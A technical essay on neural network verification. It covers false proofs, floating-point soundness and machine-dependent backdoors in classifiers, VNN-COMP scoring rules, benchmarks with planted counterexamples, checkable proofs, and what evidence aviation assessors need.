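Some reported proofs could be wrong, and in most cases nobody would notice. Researchers calculate both certified accuracy and solved-instance counts by accepting a verifier's "verified" results as correct. A counterexample is easy to check, but a proof covers far more inputs than anyone could test. Most instances also have no known answer apart from the verifiers' results.

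The proofs behind a certified-accuracy table usually come from a single verifier, and the table's attack results are a weak check on them. In the table by Melis and colleagues, for example, AutoAttack couldn't contradict any of α,β-CROWN's 6,508 proofs, because it had already failed on those images. A second verifier is a better check. Mao and colleagues found close agreement between MN-BaB and OVAL, which is reassuring, although two verifiers can share a mistake.

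VNN-COMP runs many tools on each instance, but it can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

### A perfect score that nobody can check

This safeguard can be weak, as the competition's vision-transformer benchmark shows. Its designers removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded, so other tools are unlikely to find counterexamples that expose a false proof. In 2023, the Marabou team reported proofs for 100% of the benchmark, and no competitor could refute any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

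ACT's 200 proofs on the same benchmark in 2026 are just as hard to check. ACT was much weaker on other image classifiers, which is some reason to doubt the proofs. On CIFAR-100, for example, it proved 35 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. But ACT also compares sampled runs of the network with the computed bounds, which can expose unsound bounds. We can't tell from the competition's results whether the 200 proofs are a real advance or the result of a bug.

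Penalty counts don't show whether a tool's proofs are wrong, because they combine false proofs with invalid counterexamples. Agate received 955 penalties, far more than any other tool. Its developer, David Shriver, explains in the report by Ladner and colleagues that a last-minute bug had made its counterexamples invalid.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

A verifier without bugs can still give a proof that fails in practice. Most verifiers prove statements about a network as a function of real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 2²⁴ is 2²⁴ + 2. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again, and

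$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1$$

The result depends on the order of the operations. It also depends on the precision, since both expressions give 1 in the 64-bit format.

Rounding can break properties that hold for real numbers. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a 32-bit example in which it does. The result is 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

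For most images, errors of this size shouldn't matter, because the correct label's score is higher than the others by a much larger margin. They matter if the margin is almost zero or if somebody has built the network to amplify them.

Careful verifiers already allow for their own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This guarantees that the bounds contain the exact real-number result, a property that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call theoretical soundness. They argue that users need practical soundness, which means that the bounds also contain every result the deployed network could produce. Let r(x′; E) be the set of margins that the network could compute for input x′ in an environment E, which includes the hardware, the software and the number format. The statement to prove is then

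$$\text{for all representable } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and all } z \in r(x'; E): \quad z \ge 0$$

The set can contain several results for one input, because parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order on each run.

Theoretically sound bounds can exclude the result that hardware computes. For example, adding 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ gives running totals of 512, 2²⁴ + 512 and 512, with no rounding. A verifier that follows this order gets 512 as both its lower and upper bound. If the hardware starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the ones, each 1 is lost to rounding. The final result is 0, which falls outside the bounds even though they are correct for the real-number sum.

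Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are safe if the verifier adds in the same order as the deployed network, with the same precision and rounding. If the deployment environment allows any order, bounds computed in some orders miss a possible result. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't reliably find the lowest possible result, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general.

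### Backdoors that depend on the machine

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues added sums like this one to a digit classifier that Wong and Kolter had trained to be robust at a radius of 0.1. Each sum triggers a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the network's predictions. The network classifies 98.11% of test images correctly when the backdoor is inactive and 0.11% when it is active.

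Two of the five backdoored networks react to the number format, and the other three to the order of addition. The team ran those three in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and batches of 1 or 10 images. With PyTorch on a GPU, the easiest backdoor to trigger was active for single images but inactive for batches of 10.

They then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. The verifiers included MN-BaB and β-CROWN, an earlier version of the verifier behind many certified-accuracy tables. A practically sound verifier would prove none of the images robust.

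| Backdoor trigger | Environments in which it was active | Configurations that proved no image robust |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 32-bit or 64-bit, by design | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder backdoor to luck, such as bounds that happened to be looser than necessary.

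These results are a serious concern for anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. They give much less reason to doubt published certified accuracies, because researchers don't normally put sums like these into their own networks, and the hardest backdoor was not active in any environment tested. Nobody has measured how often ordinary rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network.

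One remedy is to specify the deployment environment completely and verify the exact sequence of operations it performs. Software verifiers, which analyse program code, are meant to work at this level, but they aren't yet good enough for neural networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, they gave a correct answer on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, so about a fifth of the answers they gave were wrong.

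### When does a counterexample count?

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples, which are VNN-COMP's main protection against false proofs. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the property to within a small tolerance. Suppose a property requires y to be above zero, and the lowest value y can take is 0.00005. The property holds, and one tool correctly proves it. With a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool could submit the input where y is 0.00005, and the organisers would accept it as a counterexample. Both answers would count as correct even though they contradict each other, because the tolerance changed the problem.

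In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one with zero tolerance and one with a small tolerance (Wu, 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, message to participants). The two rankings differed only in the order of fifth and sixth place.

The 2026 rules treat inputs and outputs differently. The input must lie exactly inside the permitted region. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a CPU:

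| Output in the reference run | Points for the counterexample | Can it refute another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001 | 10 | No |
| Doesn't violate it even with the tolerance | −150 | No |

A tool with a correct proof can no longer lose points because of another tool's near miss. But in the example above, both tools would still get 10 points, so solved counts can include contradictory answers to the same instance.

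Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run in ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary might be valid there but not in real arithmetic. A verifier could then lose 150 points even though its proof is correct for the real-valued network. Fixing the software version makes the decision repeatable, but the decision still depends on the software used.

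### Hiding counterexamples in a network

Another way to test verifiers is to build instances with known answers. Zhou and colleagues do this in SoundnessBench by training networks to misclassify specific inputs that attacks are unlikely to find. For half of the labelled examples used with each network, they choose a random nearby point and train the network to give it a random wrong label. The other half have no planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

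The training has two conflicting aims. The network should give the wrong label at each planted point but the right label almost everywhere else, including at the points that attacks reach. Zhou and colleagues found that attacks find a planted point more easily if the wrong label wins by a lot, so their loss rewards its lead only up to a small margin. They also train on attack results from several recent rounds at once, because training only on the newest kept undoing earlier progress. They discard any instance on which a stronger attack succeeds or the planted point doesn't get the wrong label.

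The original SoundnessBench has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A false proof on SoundnessBench is clear evidence of an error, but a verifier that produces none may still have bugs that only appear on other networks.

VNN-COMP 2026 used a version with 60 instances on two networks:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties | Points |
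|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 530 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 440 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 210 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 110 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | −930 |

SuperSimple's basic attack found none of the hidden counterexamples, so hiding them worked against simple attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 but needed at least 20 seconds for each. Its team also designed the benchmark, which may have helped it find them.

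α,β-CROWN's single penalty, which cost it first place, was probably not for a false proof. No other tool answered the instance, so nobody had a counterexample that could have refuted a proof. The organisers more likely rejected a counterexample that α,β-CROWN had submitted. If so, its second place on this benchmark is no evidence that its proofs are unreliable.

NeuralSAT's eight penalties are more worrying because all eight are on instances where α,β-CROWN found a valid counterexample. On two of these instances, no other tool found a counterexample. If NeuralSAT's answers on those two were false proofs, nobody would have caught them without α,β-CROWN.

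### Logical formulas with known answers

Each network in Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark encodes a logical formula with between 2 and 100 variables and has two outputs. The first output reaches 1 only if every clause of the formula holds, and the second is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample must meet both conditions, so one exists only if the formula is satisfiable.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 instances correctly. SuperSimple got 31 proofs and 34 counterexamples right but had 14 penalties.

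SuperSimple's 31 correct proofs are suspicious too. Manino based the benchmark's design on the Reluplex paper. If the benchmark also uses that paper's formula for clauses, then setting every input to ½ makes the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, which is enough for the clause to count as true. The first output is then 1 whether or not the Boolean formula is satisfiable, so only the second output rules this input out. But if a verifier bounds the second output's ReLUs with straight lines, the bounds still allow that output to be zero at this input. Ruling the input out requires splitting, and SuperSimple doesn't split, so it shouldn't be able to prove any of these properties.

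The likely cause is an error exactly at the threshold. The true maximum of the first output is 1, so a bound that rounding pushed slightly below 1 would look like a proof, as would an exact tie that the program handled wrongly. Either error would produce "proofs" for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas alike, which would also explain the penalties. Comparing a verdict with a known answer doesn't test the reasoning behind it, so if this explanation is right, the competition gave SuperSimple 310 points for answers that were correct by accident.

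### Networks that are robust by construction

VeriStress-GT, the test framework from *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, generates networks for which a short mathematical argument guarantees robustness. One construction makes the network ignore the perturbation. If an input x can only vary between α and β, the expression

$$t + \max(\alpha - x,\, 0) + \max(x - \beta,\, 0)$$

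always equals t. Whatever comes after it, however large and complicated, receives the same value for every permitted input. The designers can therefore make the network as big as they like without changing the answer.

Another construction uses pairs of ReLUs that share an input s but have different constants, b > c. The difference max(s + b, 0) − max(s + c, 0) is never negative, but a verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately loses the connection between them. For example, if s is between −1 and 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1. These ranges only show that the difference is at least −1, and the errors add up over many such pairs.

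A third method computes the exact radius at which a small network stops being robust, then sets ε just below it. This produces the narrow margins at which rounding matters most. However, the computed radius depends on the numerical accuracy of an optimisation solver.

Tests with VeriStress-GT revealed several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug in popular verifiers. The tests show which true properties a verifier fails to prove and whether it reports counterexamples that don't exist. They can't reveal a false proof, because every instance is robust and "verified" is always the right answer, even from a verifier with faulty reasoning. Finding false proofs requires instances with real counterexamples, like those in SoundnessBench.

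### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could also write down its proof so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) uses tree-shaped proofs. Each branching point records how the verifier split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases, and each end point contains a list of numbers proving that no counterexample exists in that case.

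The toy network of Bunel and colleagues shows how such a list works. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −2 and 2, and its output is y = −a − b, where a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0). A counterexample would be an input that gives y ≤ −5.

Take the case where x₁ + x₂ is positive or zero. Then b is zero and a equals x₁ + x₂, which gives two equations:

$$y + a + b = 0, \qquad x_1 + x_2 - a = 0$$

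Multiplying each equation by 1 and adding them gives y + b + x₁ + x₂ = 0. In a counterexample, the left side could be at most −5 + 0 + 2 + 2 = −1, so it can't be zero. The list for this case is just the two multipliers, (1, 1). The other case works the same way.

In general, the multipliers combine the equations into a single sum, Σ cᵢvᵢ = 0, over the variables vᵢ. If lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper bounds of vᵢ, the checker has to confirm that

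$$\sum_{c_i > 0} c_i u_i + \sum_{c_i < 0} c_i l_i < 0$$

The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints in a case contradict each other. Finding them can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker also has to confirm that the tree covers every case.

Proofs in practice are often very large, partly because verifiers store many intermediate results that the final proof doesn't need. Isac and colleagues trace which results each step depends on and delete the rest. Their best method makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%. It typically adds 7% to 20% to verification time.

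Few verifiers produce such proofs so far. This method works only with verifiers that solve linear programs and split cases, and only for activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU. The best VNN-COMP tools rely mainly on fast bound propagation on GPUs, which doesn't produce these lists as a by-product. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

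A checked proof rules out errors caused by bugs in the verifier, and rounding errors too if the checker uses exact arithmetic. The proof still concerns the real-valued network, so it doesn't solve the problem that Szász and colleagues describe. To solve that problem, a checker would have to model the arithmetic used in deployment.

Even so, both communities would benefit from proof files. The 65.08% certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues report could come with 6,508 of them, and readers could confirm the figure without trusting α,β-CROWN or repeating its search. One checker could also confirm all the results in tables that mix different verifiers, so the mixing would matter less, although a stronger verifier would still prove more images.

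The competition might gain even more, since it would no longer count a proof as correct merely because no other tool had refuted it. A checker could confirm or reject ACT's 200 answers on the vision transformers. SobolBox would stop earning points for the "unsat" answers it bases on sampling. Some sound tools would also lose points until their developers added proof output, so solved counts could fall at first even if the verifiers were as good as before.

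## What would a useful measure of verification progress have to show?

Even if every reported proof were correct, the best way to summarise the results would depend on who needs them. Someone training a network wants to know which method produces the network with the best provable performance. A verifier developer wants to know which problems tools can now decide that they couldn't before. An assessor deciding whether to approve a system, for example at an aviation regulator, wants to know whether a particular property holds for one network on the inputs it will receive in use.

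For someone training a network, certified accuracy is the closest to what they need, provided that the table also gives clean accuracy and the share of undecided images. A curve showing the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy is even better. A solved-instance count is nearly useless for this purpose, because counterexamples count as solved and are easy to find when the network already misclassifies the clean image, so a less accurate network can get a higher count.

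For the developer, a solved count on fixed instances is a reasonable start, but it stays the same if a new version of the verifier decides ten instances that the old one couldn't and fails on ten that the old one could. A list of the newly decided instances would be more informative. Certified accuracy can also be useful if the network and the images stay fixed, since any increase must then come from the verifier, its settings or the hardware.

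Neither number helps the assessor much. The assessor can't tell from a certified accuracy of 65% whether a system is safe enough to approve, and a solved share of 94% mostly reflects results on networks other than the one being assessed.

### Many verifiers on the same networks

One way to compare verifiers and training methods on a common scale is to run many verifiers on the same trained networks and score them all by certified accuracy. Li and colleagues did this for their survey. They trained each of seven CIFAR-10 architectures, which had between 50 and about 200,000 neurons, once on PGD attacks and once with CROWN-IBP. They then ran 17 deterministic verifiers on the 14 networks, using the same 100 random test images, a radius of 8/255 and a limit of 60 seconds per image.

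The results for the smallest and largest architectures show that the pairing matters a great deal. MILP is an exact method that turns the network into a mixed-integer program.

| | Smallest, PGD training | Smallest, CROWN-IBP training | Largest, PGD training | Largest, CROWN-IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by MILP | 19% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Certified by CROWN | 15% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
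| Certified by IBP | 0% | 27% | 0% | 28% |
| Accuracy under PGD attack | 22% | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Clean accuracy | 33% | 31% | 66% | 46% |

IBP, which computes the crudest bounds of the three, verifies no images in the first column but has the best result of all 17 verifiers in the last. None of the 17 verified any image for the largest network with PGD training, although the attack failed on 41% of the images. Li and colleagues conclude that complete verifiers are the best choice for small networks and that fast linear bounds usually do best on larger ones. They also found that networks with certified training need a verifier that matches the training method.

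The row for the PGD attack also lets readers work out solved counts. On the smallest network with PGD training, the attack succeeds on 78 of 100 images (counting misclassified ones) and MILP proves 19 robust, which leaves 3 undecided. On the largest, the attack succeeds on 59, MILP proves none, and 41 are undecided. Certified accuracy is therefore 19% on the smallest network and 0% on the largest, while the attack and MILP together would solve 97% and 59%.

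With 100 images, the survey's result of 28% has a margin of error of about 9 points. A result of 0% can mean that a verifier was too slow or that its bounds were too loose, which are different problems for a developer. The only branch-and-bound verifier in the table is an early one, AI², so the results are a poor guide to the GPU tools that now win VNN-COMP. Repeating the evaluation with current tools would be worthwhile but slow, since the survey's runs took about two and a half months even with the 60-second limit.

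### Accuracy and run time together

Another approach is to report run time next to accuracy. Speed was the main advance of *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021), which underlies part of α,β-CROWN. CROWN's bounds couldn't fully account for the splits made by branch and bound, so earlier tools passed each subproblem to a slow linear-programming solver. β-CROWN represents the splits with adjustable parameters in the bound calculation itself, which runs quickly on a GPU. Wang and colleagues report that this is up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programs and leaves fewer timeouts. They also note that users can stop it early and keep the bounds it has reached.

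In the worst case, each additional ReLU that a verifier has to split doubles the work, so a thousandfold speedup lets it split only about ten more ReLUs in the same time (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Most instances are easier than the worst case, but a developer still needs to know which additional instances the faster verifier can solve.

More recent papers, including those by Mao and colleagues (2025) and Kaulen and colleagues (2026), also give verification times alongside accuracy. The usual summary, average time per image, is harder to interpret than it looks. If U of N images time out at the limit T, the average is

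$$\bar{t} = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(\sum_{\text{decided}} t_i + U\,T\Bigr)$$

For the ordinary CNN7 at 2/255 in Kaulen's benchmark, 658 of 10,000 images timed out at 1,000 seconds. These timeouts alone add 65.8 seconds to the average time per image, and timeouts on the wide CNN7 add 143.3 seconds to its average. A different limit would produce a very different average for the same verifier. Reporting the time for decided images separately from the number of timeouts would be clearer, as would plotting certified accuracy against time.

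### Old solvers on new machines

Run times from different years also mix better software with faster hardware. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tried to separate the two for SAT solvers. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 instances. The table gives the average number solved:

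| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Older solvers | 53 | 80 |
| Newer solvers | 94 | 191 |

The newer solvers on the old computer did slightly better on average than the older solvers on the new one. If we combine each group's three solvers into a virtual best solver, both groups solve 124 instances. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have contributed at least as much as hardware.

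However, new hardware alone adds 27 instances and new software alone adds 41, while together they add 138, so the gain can't be split into a hardware share and a software share. Modern solvers seem to depend on modern machines. MapleSat19, which won a major SAT contest in 2019, solved 195 instances on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, fewer than the 93 that a solver from 2003 solved on the new computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it heavily for current hardware, and warn that the results may not hold for other solvers or instances.

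Neural network verification results can improve through changes to the networks, as well as through better verifiers and faster hardware. The CIFAR-10 results of Mao and colleagues at 2/255 provide a small time-leap test, which combines old and new components, for training methods and verifiers. Starting from IBP training and quick IBP bounds, changing only the verifier to MN-BaB adds 1.8 points of certified accuracy, changing only the training method to MTL-IBP loses 53.6, and changing both adds 10.2. Because the effect of each change depends on the other, it makes no sense to ask what share of the 10.2 points belongs to the verifier. A complete test would need all eight combinations of old and new training methods, verifiers and hardware.

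### What a time leap would need here

The hardware would be the easiest part to arrange. The old machine could use NVIDIA's V100, a 2017 processor that VNN-COMP still offers, and the new one could use an H100.

Keeping old software usable is harder. Fichte and colleagues write that their search for old solvers "feels like digging through a burnt library". The source code of one well-known solver seems to be lost, and another no longer runs on current versions of Linux. VNN-COMP's entries are better preserved because most teams publish their code. But six of the 13 tools in 2026 list a commercial or restricted licence (optional in one case), which could make them difficult to run in 2046.

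The file format also has to last. SAT researchers have used the same one since 1993. In neural network verification, a property file in the VNN-LIB language refers to a separate network file in the ONNX format, which keeps changing. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, add that the first version of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, so developers implemented incompatible variants. The new version has precise rules, but a lasting record still has to include the version numbers of both formats, and researchers sometimes leave these out.

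Finally, the instances must suit both generations. Fichte and colleagues rejected one old collection because a modern solver finished almost every instance in under a second, and they avoided many recent instances because these were too large for the old computer. Neural network verification would have the same problem. ACAS Xu is small enough for Reluplex, but today's leading verifiers solve every instance. Vision transformers would be unsuitable too, because Reluplex can't load them.

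### Benchmarks for tracking progress

A less ambitious plan is to measure progress from year to year. The tracking benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues propose would count towards the score, but the details are still undecided. Teams can tune their tools to the instances if these stay fixed, but if the organisers draw new ones, a higher count may only mean that the new draw was easier.

Running last year's tools on this year's instances would avoid both problems, if the instances are new to everyone and the machines are the same. The organisers made this easier in 2026 by publishing their evaluation platform, which anyone can run on a local server inside a Docker container. This may not be enough over longer periods, since Fichte and colleagues advise against relying on containers such as Docker for experiments meant to be repeatable decades later. Some of the instances should also have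 known answers, so that false proofs are not counted as progress.

The 2,994 images on which α,β-CROWN timed out across Kaulen's six networks are a ready-made list of hard problems. Progress on this list would be easy to report in both communities' units. Each new proof would raise a network's certified accuracy by 0.01 points, and each new counterexample would lower the upper limit on its robust accuracy by the same amount. Either would add 1 to the solved count. Like Kaulen's benchmark, the list would put α,β-CROWN at a slight disadvantage. It is also far too long for the competition's six-hour budget, so the organisers would have to use a random sample.

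### Test images and unseen inputs

An assessor has to judge a system that will meet inputs nobody has collected yet. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the inputs a network encounters are usually a small part of all possible inputs, and that in most cases this part has no precise mathematical definition. Researchers therefore approximate it with small regions around known examples. A new photograph will almost never fall inside one of these regions. At a radius of 2/255, it would have to match a test image to within two brightness levels at every pixel, and even two photographs of the same scene can easily differ by more.

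Certified accuracy does support a statistical statement about new images. Suppose that the test images are a random sample of what the system will meet, and that nobody used them to choose the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, the robust accuracy in use then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{use}} \;\ge\; \mathrm{CA} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For the student network of Melis and colleagues, with CA = 65.08%, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, the bound is 63.2%. This guarantee is weak for safety. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one new image in a million lacks a proof, a researcher would need about 6.9 million test images and a proof for each. The guarantee also fails if the camera or the weather changes, because the test images are then no longer a random sample of the images the system receives.

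Verifying each new image as it arrives wouldn't solve the problem either. Nobody has given the new image a correct label, so a verifier could only prove that the network gives the same answer throughout the region around it, and that answer might be wrong.

### Properties that cover whole regions

Could we require robustness around every possible input instead? Not in this simple form. Any classifier that uses two labels has a boundary between them, and inputs just either side of it get different labels however close they are. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a weaker requirement that exempts inputs near the boundary. If κ is a confidence threshold, it says

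$$\text{for all } x, x' \text{ with } \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } \mathrm{conf}(x) \ge \kappa: \quad \mathrm{label}(x) = \mathrm{label}(x')$$

Checking that a network's confident answers are stable requires comparing two runs of the same network. The original VNN-LIB couldn't express this comparison, so researchers had to merge copies of the network into one file and verify that file instead of the one in use. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows several runs of a network in one property. Even so, a proof of stability would not show that the confident answers are correct.

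Rules about what the system should do can exclude wrong answers directly. Under one ACAS Xu rule, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers express this situation as a range for each of the five measurements, and a proof covers every combination of values in those ranges, including ones nobody has flown or simulated. The assessor still has to check that the rule is sensible and that the rules together cover enough of the situations the aircraft will meet.

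The cersyve benchmark goes further and covers a controller's entire bounded state space. Each network is a safety certificate that marks a set of states as safe. A verifier has to prove that every state in the set respects the safety constraints, and that if the system is in the set, the controller keeps it there at the next step. By induction, a system that starts in the set stays safe for as long as it runs. The proof relies on the benchmark's model of how the system moves, so it applies to a real vehicle only as far as that model is accurate.

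These rules are possible because the systems have few inputs, each with a physical meaning. The cersyve tasks, for instance, have two to six state variables. For images, by contrast, nobody can write down ranges of pixel values that contain all pictures of a stop sign and nothing else.

Verifying an image generator and a controller together partly avoids this problem. In VNN-COMP's LinearizeNN benchmark, which involves steering an aircraft along a taxiway, a generator network produces the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A property can then cover a range of positions and headings instead of a region around one image. But the proof applies only to images the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover fog if the generator never learned to produce it.

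### What aviation assessors ask for

The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA) in April 2023. It examines how formal methods could supply evidence for approving machine-learning systems. According to EASA's summary, these methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and whether it behaves as intended, all of which relate to certification objectives in the agency's guidance. The report doesn't recommend specific tools and concludes that the tools need to handle larger networks and more inputs.

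In slides on this work, Cofer (2023) describes robustness as how a system responds to inputs near the edge of the conditions it was designed for, and compares it to testing ordinary flight software with abnormal inputs. A high certified accuracy wouldn't show robustness in this sense, because it concerns small disturbances to typical test images.

ForMuLA's practical example is a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, for use in ground maintenance. Collins also proposed a VNN-COMP benchmark for this kind of estimator, with three types of property. Robustness properties limit how far the estimate may move when some sensor readings change by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity properties concern how the estimate responds when readings shift steadily in one direction. "If-then" properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range when the inputs are within given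 ranges. The first two types apply around individual test-set points, so even in this benchmark, much of the evidence is local.

EASA has since moved from research towards rules. Its MLEAP project, which used ACAS Xu for drones as one of its three test cases, studied how representative the data are, what guarantees exist for unseen data, and how robust models are. Verifying a network's behaviour near test images mainly addresses robustness. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes them as a general framework for systems that assist people or work with them, and says a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the framework to each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the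 agency was still moving towards these more specific requirements in September 2026.

The Reluplex paper's table of ACAS Xu safety properties is one of the oldest results tables in the verification literature and may be the most useful to an assessor. An assessor would also need the exact input ranges, the version of each network, a proof that another program can check, and a description of the hardware and software that will run the network in flight.
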